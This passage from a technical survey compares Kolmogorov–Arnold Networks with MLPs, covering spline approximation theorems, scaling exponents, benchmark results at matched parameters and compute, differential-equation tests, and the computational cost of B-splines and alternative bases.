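A KAN differs from an MLP in that its nonlinear functions are learnable and sit on the edges. To separate these differences, Liu and colleagues tried an intermediate design, the learnable activation network (LAN), in an appendix to their 2024 paper. A LAN keeps the weights of an MLP but replaces the fixed activation at each node with a spline, so every edge leaving a node carries the same curve, multiplied by a different weight.

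A LAN has far fewer parameters than a KAN of the same width, since it needs one spline per node instead of one per edge. With 100 nodes per layer and G = 5, the splines add about 500 parameters to each layer's 10,000 weights. LANs can also start from a trained MLP. Liu and colleagues did this with a network that stores an image as a function from pixel position to brightness. Making its activations learnable improved the reproduction of the image and added about 4% to the parameter count.

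Liu and colleagues report that LANs seem to be more accurate than MLPs but less accurate than KANs. Yu and colleagues later found that MLPs with spline activations matched or beat KANs at fitting formulas. The results on readability were clearer. When Liu and colleagues trained LANs on the small formulas for which KANs had produced clean diagrams, they found the LANs much harder to read. They suspect that the weights leave so much freedom that the learned curves need not resemble the functions in the formula, and they tentatively conclude that a readable network cannot have separate weights. The evidence is a handful of toy examples, but it suggests that putting the curves on the edges matters more for readability than for accuracy.

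### What equivalence means for interpretability

The expressions (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) and x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 are the same function, but only the first makes it obvious where the function is zero. Similarly, a KAN could be easier to understand than an MLP that computes the same function.

The B-spline form does help a reader, because it gathers the coefficients of an edge into one curve. In the ReLU form, each weight affects the function globally, which Actor and colleagues note makes the weights harder to interpret. After converting a KAN into an MLP, a reader could still recover each curve by adding up the units that came from its edge. An MLP trained in the usual way has no such groups, because each unit typically receives a mixture of all its inputs.

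Writing a network as a KAN is not enough to make it readable. Schoots and colleagues suggest that users could train a ReLU network, convert it into a KAN and benefit from the KAN's interpretability. With their method, every edge function would be a straight line or a line with one bend. The plots would differ only in slope and height, and would contain the same information as the original, unreadable table of weights. Schoots and colleagues themselves warn that the edge functions of a KAN can be very complex, with many segments that rise and fall.

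The conversions can't show whether training will produce a few simple curves that a person can follow. Testing that requires training networks on problems with known answers and checking people's interpretations of the networks against those answers.

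## Does the error of a KAN fall faster as it grows?

The claim of faster scaling rests on a theorem about splines and on tests with functions whose structure was known in advance.

### The theorem

Suppose some KAN of a fixed shape computes a function f exactly, and each of its edge functions has k + 1 continuous derivatives. Liu and colleagues prove that splines of order k on a grid of G intervals can replace these edge functions with an error of at most

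C·G^{−(k+1)}

at every point, where C does not depend on G. For cubic splines the bound falls as G⁻⁴. At a fixed shape the number of parameters grows in proportion to G once the grid is fine, which gives the claimed scaling exponent of 4. The theorem covers derivatives too, at the cost of one power of G for each. Errors in the slope fall as G⁻³, for example, which matters when a network has to solve a differential equation.

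The exponent comes from ordinary spline theory. A cubic polynomial can approximate a smooth curve on an interval of width h with an error of about h⁴ times the curve's fourth derivative, so halving h divides the error by about 16.

The rest of the proof extends this accuracy to the whole network. It starts with the exact network and replaces one layer at a time with splines, from the last layer back to the first. Each replacement changes the output by at most a constant times G^{−(k+1)}, and the total error of a network with L layers is at most the sum of these L changes.

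### What the constant hides

The constant C depends on how steep the later layers are, because they can magnify errors made earlier. For example, the function f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²), with both inputs between −1 and 1, has a [2, 1, 1] KAN with a sine and a square in the first layer and an exponential in the second. The inner sum lies between −1 and 2, where the slope of the exponential reaches e², or about 7.4. If the two inner splines are each off by 0.001, the sum can be off by 0.002 and the output by about 0.015. Slopes multiply from layer to layer, so an error that passes through three layers this steep can grow about 400-fold.

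C is also larger when the edge functions bend more sharply. The fourth derivative of sin(20x) reaches 160,000, compared with 1 for sin(x), so sin(20x) needs a grid 20 times finer for the same accuracy.

The number of inputs matters because it determines the number of edges. A [100, 1, 1] KAN has 101 edges, so N parameters give each edge about N/101 intervals. In terms of N, the bound is therefore C·101⁴·N⁻⁴, and 101⁴ is about 100 million. In the slides for their talk on expressiveness, Wang and colleagues write the law as poly(n)·N^{−(k+1)}, where poly(n) is an unspecified polynomial in the number of inputs n. Liu and colleagues left the dependence of C on the dimension to future work.

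### Rival exponents

A factor of 100 million is still small compared with the curse of dimensionality, which makes the size that general methods need grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with ten points per input has 100 points for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. With N points in d dimensions, the spacing is about N^{−1/d}, so the error of a spline falls only as N^{−(k+1)/d}. Sharma and Kaplan proposed this exponent for neural networks, with d as the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs.

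Other theories avoid the dependence on d by assuming structure. Michaud and colleagues considered functions built from one-input operations, such as sines and squares, and the two-input operations of addition and multiplication. No step has more than two inputs, so d becomes 2. Poggio and colleagues obtained m/2 for compositions of parts with m derivatives, which is the same when m = k + 1. For cubic pieces, the theories compare as follows:

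| Assumption about the target | Exponent | Value for k = 3 | Doubling the parameters divides the error by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 100 dimensions | (k+1)/d | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Built from one- and two-input operations | (k+1)/2 | 2 | 4 |
| Built from smooth one-variable functions and addition | k+1 | 4 | 16 |

Multiplication reduces to squares and sums, so every smooth function in Michaud and colleagues' class also has a smooth KAN representation. For these functions, the exponent of 4 improves on their estimate, which treats each two-input step as an arbitrary surface. If a function contains an arbitrary surface of two variables, it may have no smooth KAN representation, and then the theorem does not apply.

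### The five toy functions

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on five functions for which they knew a smooth representation:

| Function | Shape of its KAN |
|---|---|
| J₀(20x), a Bessel function | [1, 1] |
| exp(sin(πx) + y²) | [2, 1, 1] |
| xy | [2, 2, 1] |
| exp((1/100)·Σ sin²(πx_i/2)), with 100 inputs | [100, 1, 1] |
| exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))) | [4, 4, 2, 1] |

They gave each KAN a suitable shape and refined its grid from G = 3 to G = 1,000. For comparison, they trained MLPs of various depths and widths with the same optimiser. The KANs came close to the predicted exponent of 4, while the MLPs improved slowly and soon plateaued. The gap between KANs and MLPs was widest for the function with 100 inputs.

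Two of the five functions are of little use for testing networks. A [1, 1] KAN is a single spline, so the first function only tests spline theory. The third, xy, needs only lines and parabolas, which cubic splines reproduce exactly on any grid. Ni and colleagues left it out of their own scaling comparison for this reason. The fourth function is also favourable, because each of its inner functions carries a factor of 1/100, so the errors of the 100 inner splines are averaged instead of summed.

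Choosing a suitable shape matters a great deal. On the fifth function, a two-layer [4, 9, 1] KAN did much worse than a three-layer one. An extreme case is a [2, 1] KAN trained on xy. It can only add a function of x to a function of y. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best such sum is zero everywhere, so the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, stays at 1/3 however fine the grid.

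Even when a KAN had the right shape, its error after training fell more slowly than the theorem's rate. For exp(sin(πx) + y²), the RMSE of a [2, 1, 1] KAN fell roughly as G⁻³ instead of G⁻⁴, so doubling the grid cut the error 8-fold instead of 16-fold. Liu and colleagues found that a few test points, probably near the boundary, had much larger errors than the rest, and that the median error fell at a rate closer to G⁻⁴. But by the theorem, there are splines that are accurate at every point, including the boundary, so training had failed to find them.

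In a separate measurement, the error fell more slowly. *FI-KAN* (2026), which proposes a variant with fractal basis functions, also fits a standard KAN to a smooth exponential-sine target, using grids from G = 3 to G = 20. The standard KAN's mean squared error fell with an exponent of 3.21 in the number of parameters. The corresponding exponent for the RMSE is about 1.6, so doubling the parameters cut the RMSE to about a third.

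The MLPs' poor results may also be due to difficulties in training. Ni and colleagues built a target from 64 sine waves, each depending on one of 64 inputs. An MLP with 64 sine units can represent it exactly, and with weights set by hand its mean squared error was 2 × 10⁻¹³. After training from a random start, the same network still had an error of 0.54, compared with about 1 for a constant prediction. When they specified which inputs each unit should use and left the rest to training, the error fell below 10⁻⁵. A KAN's first layer treats each input separately from the start, which gives it an advantage on targets of this kind.

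### Grid extension

Liu and colleagues refined the grids during training, a technique they call grid extension. They trained a KAN with a coarse grid for 200 steps, fitted a finer spline to each learned curve by least squares, and continued training from there. An MLP has no equivalent of the grid, and in the usual scaling experiments each larger MLP starts from scratch.

The training error drops suddenly after each refinement and then levels off. At G = 1,000 the optimiser stopped making progress.

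Error on new data falls and then rises as the grid gets finer. The [2, 5, 1] network described earlier began to overfit near G = 50 instead of the predicted 67. The predicted value is the 1,000 samples divided by the number of edges, so it is about 333 for a [2, 1, 1] network, which has three edges instead of 15. Liu and colleagues found that this smaller network could use finer grids before overfitting and reached a lower error. *Deterministic Global Optimization over trained Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) reports the same fall and rise for some, but not all, of the other functions it tests.

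The scaling law therefore holds only once the grid is fine enough to resolve the edge functions, and only while there are enough data to fit a finer grid. It also applies only to refining the grid of a KAN with a fixed shape, and doesn't predict how the error changes when a KAN gets wider or deeper.

### Does the architecture escape the curse?

Liu and colleagues write that KANs exploit a function's low-dimensional structure "while MLPs do not". MLP theory contradicts this as a general statement. Ni and colleagues point to work by Mhaskar, Poggio and others, published years before KANs, on functions that combine d inputs two at a time in a tree. If each two-input part has n derivatives, an MLP with connections that follow the same tree needs on the order of (d − 1)·ε^{−2/n} units to reach an error of ε. The number of inputs multiplies the size but does not enter the exponent.

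For n = 4 this gives an exponent of 2 instead of the KAN's 4, but for a broader class of functions. The exact conversion from KANs to MLPs produces an MLP whose parameter count grows as G² instead of G. So on the KAN's own class, an MLP can achieve an exponent of at least 2 on any target where the spline KAN achieves 4. If we count only non-zero weights, the MLP's exponent is also 4.

Without an assumption about structure, KANs suffer from the curse of dimensionality too. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that no method avoids it for smooth functions in general, and Ni and colleagues have since calculated a minimum size for spline KANs of any depth. They consider all functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1. Dividing the range of each input into M parts gives M^d cells, and a function can have a small smooth bump in any subset of them. Every such function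 belongs to the class, so a network that can approximate the whole class must be able to produce every pattern of bumps.

The number of cells on which an MLP can do this grows at most as the square of its parameter count. Converting a KAN to an MLP at most squares the parameter count, up to a constant. A KAN therefore needs at least on the order of M^{d/4} parameters. M depends on the required accuracy, since smaller bumps fit into more cells. Even with M = 2, this minimum doubles with every four additional inputs. The proof does not cover KANs with the SiLU term.

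Wang and colleagues prove that very deep KANs with P parameters can reach an error of order P^{−2s/d} on general functions of d variables with s derivatives. This exponent is twice the classical s/d, but for s = 4 and d = 100 it is only 0.08. They derived the rate by rewriting MLPs as KANs with just two grid intervals, so MLPs have the same rate, although Noorizadegan and colleagues attribute the doubling to the compositional structure of KANs and their high-order splines. Wang and colleagues add that the rate is unattainable in practice because it requires parameters of unlimited precision.

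Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: Approximation and Learning Guarantees for Functions and their Derivatives*, extend the theory to Besov spaces, which classify smoothness more finely than counting derivatives does. They prove that their networks can approximate a function and its derivatives together. They describe the number of samples needed as "dimension-free" in the abstract, but for error ε and d inputs it grows as ε^{−2−d/α}, apart from logarithms, where α measures smoothness. With α = 5, that is ε⁻⁴ for ten inputs and ε⁻²² for a hundred, so the dimension stops mattering only for extremely smooth functions. Their layers also multiply the inputs by a weight matrix before applying learned functions at the nodes, which makes them closer to MLPs with learnable activations than to the original KAN.

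### How fast a KAN learns from data

Approximation theorems compare a network with a function that is already known. In practice, a network has to estimate the function from a limited number of noisy measurements. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025) study this problem for two-layer KANs in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*. If the target is a KAN of this kind whose one-variable functions have r derivatives, they prove that the best-fitting spline KAN has an expected squared error of order

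(log n / n)^{2r/(2r+1)}

after n measurements. No method can do better on this class, apart from the logarithm. For r = 2 the exponent is 0.8, whatever the number of inputs. For general functions with two derivatives, the best possible exponent is 0.44 with five inputs and 0.17 with twenty. Liu, Chatzi and Lai attribute the difference to the assumed structure of the target, "not an escape" from the general limit.

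Their experiments support this. They fitted KANs to sums of one-variable functions, passed through an outer function, and gave the KANs the matching structure. As the number of inputs rose from 5 to 20, the KANs kept learning at least as fast as predicted, but a nearest-neighbour method, which averages nearby data points without using the structure, almost stopped improving.

The MLPs also learned at much the same rate as the KANs. Over three targets, the KANs' exponents were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.85 and the MLPs' were 0.95, 0.77 and 0.68, so neither was consistently faster. But the MLPs had larger squared errors, typically 123 times the KANs' on the five-input target and 4.1 and 1.4 times on the other two. Liu, Chatzi and Lai attribute this gap to the structure they had built into the KANs, which the MLPs had to learn.

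The theory also implies that the grid size should grow as n^{1/(2r+1)}. For r = 2, doubling the grid takes 32 times as much data. In the experiments, the best grid grew from about 8 points with 400 measurements to about 23 with 51,200. With noisy data, the useful grids are much coarser than those in the toy experiments.

The learned curves need not converge as the error shrinks. Doubling every inner function and halving the input of the outer function leaves the prediction unchanged, so two equally accurate KANs can have different curves. With several hidden nodes, part of one node's function can sometimes move to another. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that a KAN with a single hidden node has unique curves, up to a common sign, if the inner functions are centred and scaled in a standard way, at least two of them vary, and the outer function always rises or always falls. They leave the case of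 several nodes open.

*Generalization Bounds and Model Complexity for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) bounds how much worse a KAN can do on new data than on its training data. The bound grows with the size of the coefficients and with the product of the layers' steepness, which also appears in the constant C. It depends on the number of nodes only through a logarithm. Finer grids have steeper bumps, which loosens the bound. In the paper's experiments, this measure of complexity closely tracked the excess error of trained KANs.

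### Scaling on images

In *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Čadež, Lee and Kim (2026) measured how the error of three KAN variants falls with the number of training images. Two of the variants use basis functions other than splines. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the loss at first stayed near the level of random guessing, then fell with exponents between 0.4 and 1.5, and finally slowed to exponents between 0.06 and 0.6. For one of the smallest networks, the slowdown came at about 9,300 images, after which doubling the data reduced the loss by only about 7%.

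On a physics task, estimating the parameters of a magnet from simulated images, the KANs' exponents ranged from 1.28 to 2.59, compared with 0.82 to 2.29 for MLPs in an earlier study. That favours the KANs, but the comparison is not matched, because Čadež and colleagues cropped the KANs' images from 100 × 100 pixels to 28 × 28. The KANs' exponents also stayed about the same as the networks grew, while the MLPs' exponents increased.

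Čadež and colleagues then found that, in the variant built on Gottlieb polynomials, nearly all the edge functions in a layer had the same shape and differed only in size and sign. On the magnet task, this remained true while the error fell by several orders of magnitude. An MLP has essentially the same structure, with one shared function multiplied by a different number on each edge. The improvement therefore came mainly from adjusting those numbers, whereas the theorem's exponent comes from fitting each function more accurately.

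## Which is more accurate when parameters and compute are matched?

An MLP may be more accurate than a KAN at a given size, even if the KAN's error falls faster as the network grows. The comparison depends on how size is measured, because a KAN edge has more parameters than an MLP weight and needs far more arithmetic.

### What counts as the same size

Yu and colleagues derived formulas for the cost of each kind of layer. In their count, a KAN edge has G + k + 3 parameters and takes

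9k(G + 1.5k) + 2G − 2.5k + 3

arithmetic operations. With G = 5 and k = 3, that is 11 parameters and 262 operations. (The eight coefficients and two size factors described earlier make only ten, but the difference is small.) An MLP weight is one parameter and takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

Take a network that sorts dry beans into seven varieties from 16 measurements. A KAN with one hidden layer of eight nodes has 184 edges, 2,039 parameters and about 48,200 operations. At least three MLPs could claim to be its equal:

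| Matched on | Hidden nodes in the MLP | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 8 | 199 | 368 |
| Parameters | 85 | 2,047 | 3,910 |
| Operations | 1,048 | 25,159 | 48,208 |

A KAN could easily beat the first of these and lose to the last. In the MNIST test described earlier, for instance, the KAN was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than an MLP of the same shape but had roughly ten times as many parameters.

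The operation count depends on the software as well as the architecture. Yu and colleagues' formula counts the B-spline bumps separately for every edge, which is how the original code computes them. If the edges leaving a node share a grid, a program can compute the bumps once per node, and each edge then needs only about 20 operations. Matching an MLP to the original count therefore gives it a larger budget than matching it to a more efficient KAN program would.

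### The original comparisons

Liu and colleagues compared networks mainly by parameter count. For the fifteen special functions, they tried MLPs of width 5 and 100 and KANs of width 5, all with two to six layers, and plotted the lowest error at each parameter count. The KANs did better on every function. The best KAN of any size typically had an error five or six times lower than the best MLP of any size. The gap ranged from 13% for a modified Bessel function to a factor of about 330 for a Legendre function.

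Unpruned KANs had lower error than MLPs on 13 of 27 Feynman equations and higher error on the other 14, even though the KANs had many more parameters. All these networks had layers of five nodes, so the KANs had many times more parameters once their grids became fine. If we also count pruned KANs and KANs with hand-chosen shapes, the best KAN beats the MLP on 18 equations, but that gives the KANs three attempts and the MLPs one. Liu and colleagues point out that these equations are mostly smooth or monotonic, whereas special functions often oscillate. That would fit the evidence on spectral bias, since MLPs are slow to learn rapid variations.

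The KAN's hundredfold advantage on the Poisson equation is in mean squared error (10⁻⁷ against 10⁻⁵), so its typical error at a point was about ten times smaller. The true solution, sin(πx)·sin(πy²), is also a formula that suits a KAN.

*Singularity Formation* (2026) repeats these experiments and adds a test against stronger baselines, in which a network stores an image as a function of pixel position. One baseline was an MLP with random Fourier features, which takes sine waves of the position as inputs and can therefore learn fine detail more easily. The MLPs were either as wide as the KAN or about three times as wide, and the wider ones had roughly as many parameters as the KAN. The KAN reproduced the image more accurately than any of them.

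### The broadest test

Yu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 28 datasets and compared them at equal parameters and at equal operations:

| Task | Datasets | Equal parameters | Equal operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data | 8 | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1 | Much the same |
| Images | 8 | MLP ahead on 8 | MLP ahead on 8 |
| Audio | 2 | MLP ahead on 2 | MLP ahead on 2 |
| Text | 2 | One each | MLP ahead on 2, one narrowly |
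| Formulas | 8 | KAN ahead on 7 | KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1 |

The formulas came from Liu and colleagues' special functions, so this part of the study confirms the original result at equal parameters. At equal operations, most of the KANs' advantage disappeared, and the two kinds of network were about even on five of the eight formulas.

The MLPs with spline activations matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. They also caught up with the KANs on the two tabular datasets where ordinary MLPs had not been ahead. The splines made little difference on images. It also mattered little whether the splines came before or after the weights, or whether each connection or each node had its own. The KANs' advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come from having flexible curves somewhere in the network, not specifically on the edges.

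The study's weaknesses do not all favour the same type of network. In the main tests, the KANs' hidden layers had at most 16 nodes, and some had only two, while the MLPs' had 32 to 1,024 on everything except the formulas. The KANs had to pass images with hundreds of pixels through a handful of nodes, and wider KANs with coarser grids might have done better. Training lasted only 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on nearly all the non-formula datasets.

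On tabular, audio and text data, the MLPs also had normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network in a stable range, and the KANs did not. Yu and colleagues tried to compensate by testing KANs with wider grids. The difference in normalisation can't explain the results on images, where neither type of network had these layers and the MLPs were more accurate every time.

Finally, Yu and colleagues reported the best test score reached at any point in training, which favors lucky runs. This probably helped the KANs, because the settings listed for tabular data allow twelve times as many configurations for KANs as for MLPs.

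The choice of optimiser does not seem to explain the results either. Liu and colleagues trained their KANs with LBFGS, which uses information about the curvature of the error, whereas Yu and colleagues mostly used the more common Adam. When Yu and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons with LBFGS, and with KANs up to 32 nodes wide, the type of network that had been more accurate before was still more accurate in each one.

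### Tabular and collider data

Poeta, Giobergia and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data*, also matched parameters and got nearly the opposite result. KANs were more accurate on eight of nine public datasets, although they led by less than a quarter of a percentage point on five of those eight.

The KANs had their largest lead on a million poker hands, classifying 99.9% correctly compared with 92.4% for the MLPs. Hands with nothing or a single pair make up 92.4% of all five-card hands, so the MLPs had probably learned little beyond those two classes.

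Poeta and colleagues used a single hidden layer, no normalisation and ten epochs of training, while Yu and colleagues' MLPs had normalisation and up to two hidden layers. Both studies include a dataset of beans, on which Yu and colleagues found MLPs ahead and Poeta and colleagues found KANs ahead by 0.05 points. Gaps that small could easily come from such training choices. The KANs took roughly twice as long per epoch as the MLPs. Poeta and colleagues note that methods based on decision trees typically do better than either network on this kind of data.

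Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, report that KANs were more accurate than MLPs on nine of twelve datasets, with a mean advantage of 1.8 points. Both networks had two hidden layers of 16 nodes on all but the three multilabel datasets, where each example can have several labels at once, so the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. On the multilabel datasets, the KANs had half the width of the MLPs and four to five times the parameters, and the MLPs were more accurate on two of the three.

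The KANs took about 50 to 2,300 times as long to train as the MLPs. The MLPs also had dropout, which randomly switches off nodes during training and can make a network with only 16 nodes per layer less accurate. Toledo and colleagues did not tune any settings. Their results show that a KAN can be somewhat more accurate than a much smaller MLP, but not which is more accurate when the two are the same size.

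*KAN We Improve on HEP Classification Tasks?* (Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh, 2025) compared the two kinds of network on simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The networks had to distinguish collisions that produce a Higgs boson and one top quark from those that produce a Higgs boson and a top–antitop pair. They used 22 measured quantities as inputs and trained on 200,000 collisions. Each run continued until the error on separate validation data stopped improving, which avoids the problem of short training. KANs with two and four layers reached about 83% accuracy. Erdmann and colleagues found no advantage for KANs at a given number of parameters over a range of widths and depths.

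### Differential equations

A network can learn to solve a differential equation without seeing examples of the solution. It takes a position as input and outputs an estimate of the solution there. Training reduces how much these estimates violate the equation and its boundary conditions at many sample points. Liu and colleagues used this method in their Poisson test.

Shukla, Toscano and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive and FAIR comparison between MLP and KAN representations*, tested the original spline KAN and a faster variant with Chebyshev polynomials as its basis functions. They also tried reweighting, a training technique that gives more weight to sample points with large errors. A selection of their results:

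| Problem | MLP parameters | MLP error | KAN parameters | KAN error | KAN time per step, relative to the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz, spline KAN | 304 | 1.03% | 300 | 0.74% | 71 |
| Helmholtz, Chebyshev KAN | 304 | 1.03% | 350 | 0.53% | 2.9 |
| Same, both reweighted | 304 | 0.35% | 350 | 0.38% | 2.3 |
| Helmholtz, matched on time, both reweighted | 30,300 | 0.21% | 15,840 | 0.16% | 1.0 |
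| Allen–Cahn, spline KAN | 50,049 | 1.5% | 6,721 | 58% | 115 |

On the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, both KANs were more accurate than the plain MLP at about the same number of parameters. But reweighting improved the MLP more than switching to either KAN did. At equal time per step, the Chebyshev KAN was slightly more accurate with half the parameters. On a harder version with shorter waves, it had a quarter of the MLP's parameters and an error of 0.38%, compared with the MLP's 1.72%. Without reweighting, the KAN's training broke down on that version.

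On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, the MLP was instead more accurate than the spline KAN. The networks were not evenly matched, because the MLP had seven times as many parameters and the benefit of reweighting. But a Chebyshev KAN with about as many parameters as the spline KAN reduced the error to 5%, so size alone doesn't explain the spline KAN's failure.

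Shukla and colleagues also trained networks to map one function to another, such as the initial state of a fluid to its later state. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, a Chebyshev KAN had about half the MLP's error, but it used 20% more parameters and took twice as long per step. On flow through porous rock, the MLP had 1.6% error and the KAN 2.2%, although the MLP had only a quarter as many parameters. When they added 10% noise to the trained networks' inputs on the rock problem, the KAN did better, with 2.3% error compared with the MLP's 3.5%.

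A more recent benchmark favours the original spline KAN. In *A Unified Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Dzimah, Rubio Herranz and colleagues (2026) compared small networks, with about 100 to 700 parameters, on nine differential equations. They matched parameter counts and training steps, and averaged the results over ten random starts. The best KAN had a lower error than the best MLP on all nine equations, by factors from 1.9 for the heat equation to 40 for logistic growth. The KANs' errors also varied much less between starts. Dzimah and colleagues did not compare computing time, because they consider accuracy more important in this field.

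Some of the MLPs in this benchmark appear to have barely trained. On the logistic equation, whose solution is a simple S-shaped curve, the MLPs with two hidden layers had an average error of 60%, compared with 0.08% for those with one. A different learning rate might have prevented such large errors, but the KANs and MLPs all used the same one. Dzimah and colleagues also excluded techniques like Shukla and colleagues' reweighting to isolate the effect of the architecture. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that small KANs are easier to train with plain settings, but weaker evidence that they beat well-tuned MLPs.

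Noorizadegan and colleagues observe that even studies designed to be fair reach contradictory conclusions. They cite work by Farea and Celebi in which the best basis function varied by equation, so there may be no single answer on whether KANs or MLPs are more accurate. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes MLPs as often the more robust and efficient starting point.

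### Pressure on a wing

Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, compared a KAN with an MLP, first using the best networks they could find and then using networks of similar size. The task was to predict the air pressure at 597 points around the cross-section of a wing, given the speed and angle of flight. They had 98 simulations and used 39 for training. They took the MLP settings from an earlier study that had tuned them, and ran their own search for the KAN, a Chebyshev variant.

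The best KAN had 6,875 parameters and the MLP had 725,249. On new flight conditions, the KAN's root-mean-square error was 11% higher than the MLP's, and its mean absolute error was 61% higher. A graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the wing, was more accurate than both.

A KAN nearly matched an MLP a hundred times its size, but when Jaraiz and colleagues shrank the MLP to about the size of the KAN, it performed similarly, though typically a bit worse. Most of the large MLP's parameters had contributed very little, so the hundredfold ratio greatly overstated the KAN's efficiency.

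The best small MLPs kept all 11 hidden layers, whereas the best KAN had two. Similarly, *MLPs and KANs for data-driven learning in physical problems* (2025) reports that KANs do better than MLPs when both are shallow.

The KAN was also much harder to set up. Only 312 of 2,472 randomly chosen configurations trained successfully, and most of the others failed because their gradients grew out of control. Even with good settings, the KAN gave poor results from some random starts, while the MLP was much less sensitive. Shukla and colleagues also saw Chebyshev KANs diverge, and traced part of the problem to rounding errors at high polynomial degrees.

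### The pattern across tasks

KANs do best when a network must precisely reproduce a function of a few inputs, especially one that oscillates. Each input in such a function has its own meaning, and a flexible curve can capture its effect. In an image, the brightness of a single pixel means little without the pixels around it. An MLP can combine many pixels using one parameter per connection, while a KAN uses eleven, mostly to shape a curve that may not matter. This would explain why splines helped Yu and colleagues' MLPs with formulas but not with images. Tabular data fall in between, and which network is more accurate there seems to depend on how researchers train each one.

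Most of the KANs' clear wins are at equal parameters, which is the right comparison when memory is limited. When computing time is the limit, the networks should be matched on operations or time. There is much less evidence for KANs on that basis, apart from a few cases such as the Chebyshev KAN on the Helmholtz equation. For someone who wants to read the network, the number of connections matters more. At equal parameters, a KAN with G = 5 and k = 3 has only about a tenth as many connections as an MLP, though each one is a curve instead of a number.

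## Why are KANs slow, and do other basis functions help?

Most of a KAN's extra computing time goes into B-splines. The original software computes them with the Cox–de Boor recursion, which for an evenly spaced grid reads:

B_{i,0}(x) = 1 if t_i ≤ x < t_{i+1}, and 0 otherwise

B_{i,k}(x) = [(x − t_i)·B_{i,k−1}(x) + (t_{i+k+1} − x)·B_{i+1,k−1}(x)] / (kh)

The t_i are the grid points and h is the distance between them. The recursion starts with a box of height 1 on each interval, and each pass blends neighbouring functions into wider, smoother ones. With G = 5 and k = 3, the program adds three intervals at each end of the grid. Three passes turn the resulting 11 boxes into 10 triangles, then 9 quadratic bumps, then 8 cubic ones. The passes must run one after another. At most four of the eight cubic bumps are nonzero at any given input, but the program computes them all.

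Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks, are poorly suited to this recursion. They are fastest when doing thousands of multiplications at once on data they have already loaded, as in a large matrix multiplication. The recursion is a chain of small steps that keep reading and writing intermediate results. *ReLU-KAN* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 500 training steps of a small [4, 4, 2, 1] KAN took 19 seconds on an ordinary processor and 34 seconds on a GPU.

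### Computing each bump once

The original software copied each input once for each output so that it could compute the bumps separately for every edge. For a layer with 784 inputs and 64 outputs and a batch of 256 examples, that means computing about 103 million bump values, compared with 1.6 million if the grids are shared.

Efficient-KAN, a 2024 rewrite by a programmer known as Blealtan, computes only these shared values and then multiplies them by a single matrix of all the layer's coefficients. The original software, too, stopped copying its inputs in June 2024, according to *KANLib* (Hoever and Schiele, 2026).

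The single multiplication adds up the contributions of all the edges without storing them separately. The program therefore can't penalise edges by the size of their output, as the original KAN does to make its diagrams sparse and easier to read. Efficient-KAN penalises large coefficients instead.

With shared bumps, a KAN does one multiplication and one addition per coefficient, just as an MLP does per weight. At equal parameters, the only large extra work is computing the bumps, and the amount depends on the number of inputs, not edges. Computing them can still take most of the time. In *InKAN*, Mysore (2026) timed a layer of the size above on an Apple GPU. The recursion took 1.44 of the 1.58 milliseconds (91%), and multiplying by the coefficients took 0.09. *KANtize* (2026) reports shares of up to 98% in fully connected KANs and 78–84% in convolutional ones, which apply the same small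 filter across an image.

For evenly spaced grids, a formula from the 1940s gives the cubic bump without recursion:

N(u) = (1/6)·[u₊³ − 4(u − 1)₊³ + 6(u − 2)₊³ − 4(u − 3)₊³ + (u − 4)₊³]

Here u is the distance from the bump's left end, measured in grid intervals, and z₊ means max(0, z). At the peak, u = 2, the formula gives (8 − 4)/6 = 2/3. At u = 5, outside the bump, the terms are 125 − 256 + 162 − 32 + 1, which add up to zero. Further out, the terms get so large that rounding errors keep them from cancelling. Mysore found that with G = 100, the sum of the bumps at a point, which should be 1, could be off by 0.88. InKAN avoids this by replacing any u below 0 with 0 and any u above 4 with 4. Its forward pass, the calculation of outputs from inputs, was 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than Efficient-KAN's on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

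InKAN uses these powers only to calculate the bumps, and training still adjusts B-spline coefficients. *TruKAN* (2026) uses the powers themselves as the basis. Its training steps were three to four times faster than those of the KANs it was compared with, and it used 134.5 megabytes of memory, while they used at least 571. But its coefficients no longer act locally, and the similar ReLU versions in Southworth and colleagues' experiments gained almost nothing from finer grids.

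### Other bumps

Many variants replace the B-splines with a different basis:

| Basis | A typical basis function | Where its coefficient affects the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−(x − x_i)²/(2σ²)) | Mostly near x_i |
| ReLU bump | 16·[ReLU(e − x)·ReLU(x − s)]²/(e − s)⁴ | Only between s and e |
| Wavelet | (1 − u²)·exp(−u²/2), with u = (x − b)/a | Mostly near b |
| Sinc | sin(πu)/(πu), with u = (x − x_i)/h | Everywhere, fading slowly |
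| Chebyshev | cos(n·arccos x) | Everywhere |
| Fourier | cos(nx) and sin(nx) | Everywhere |

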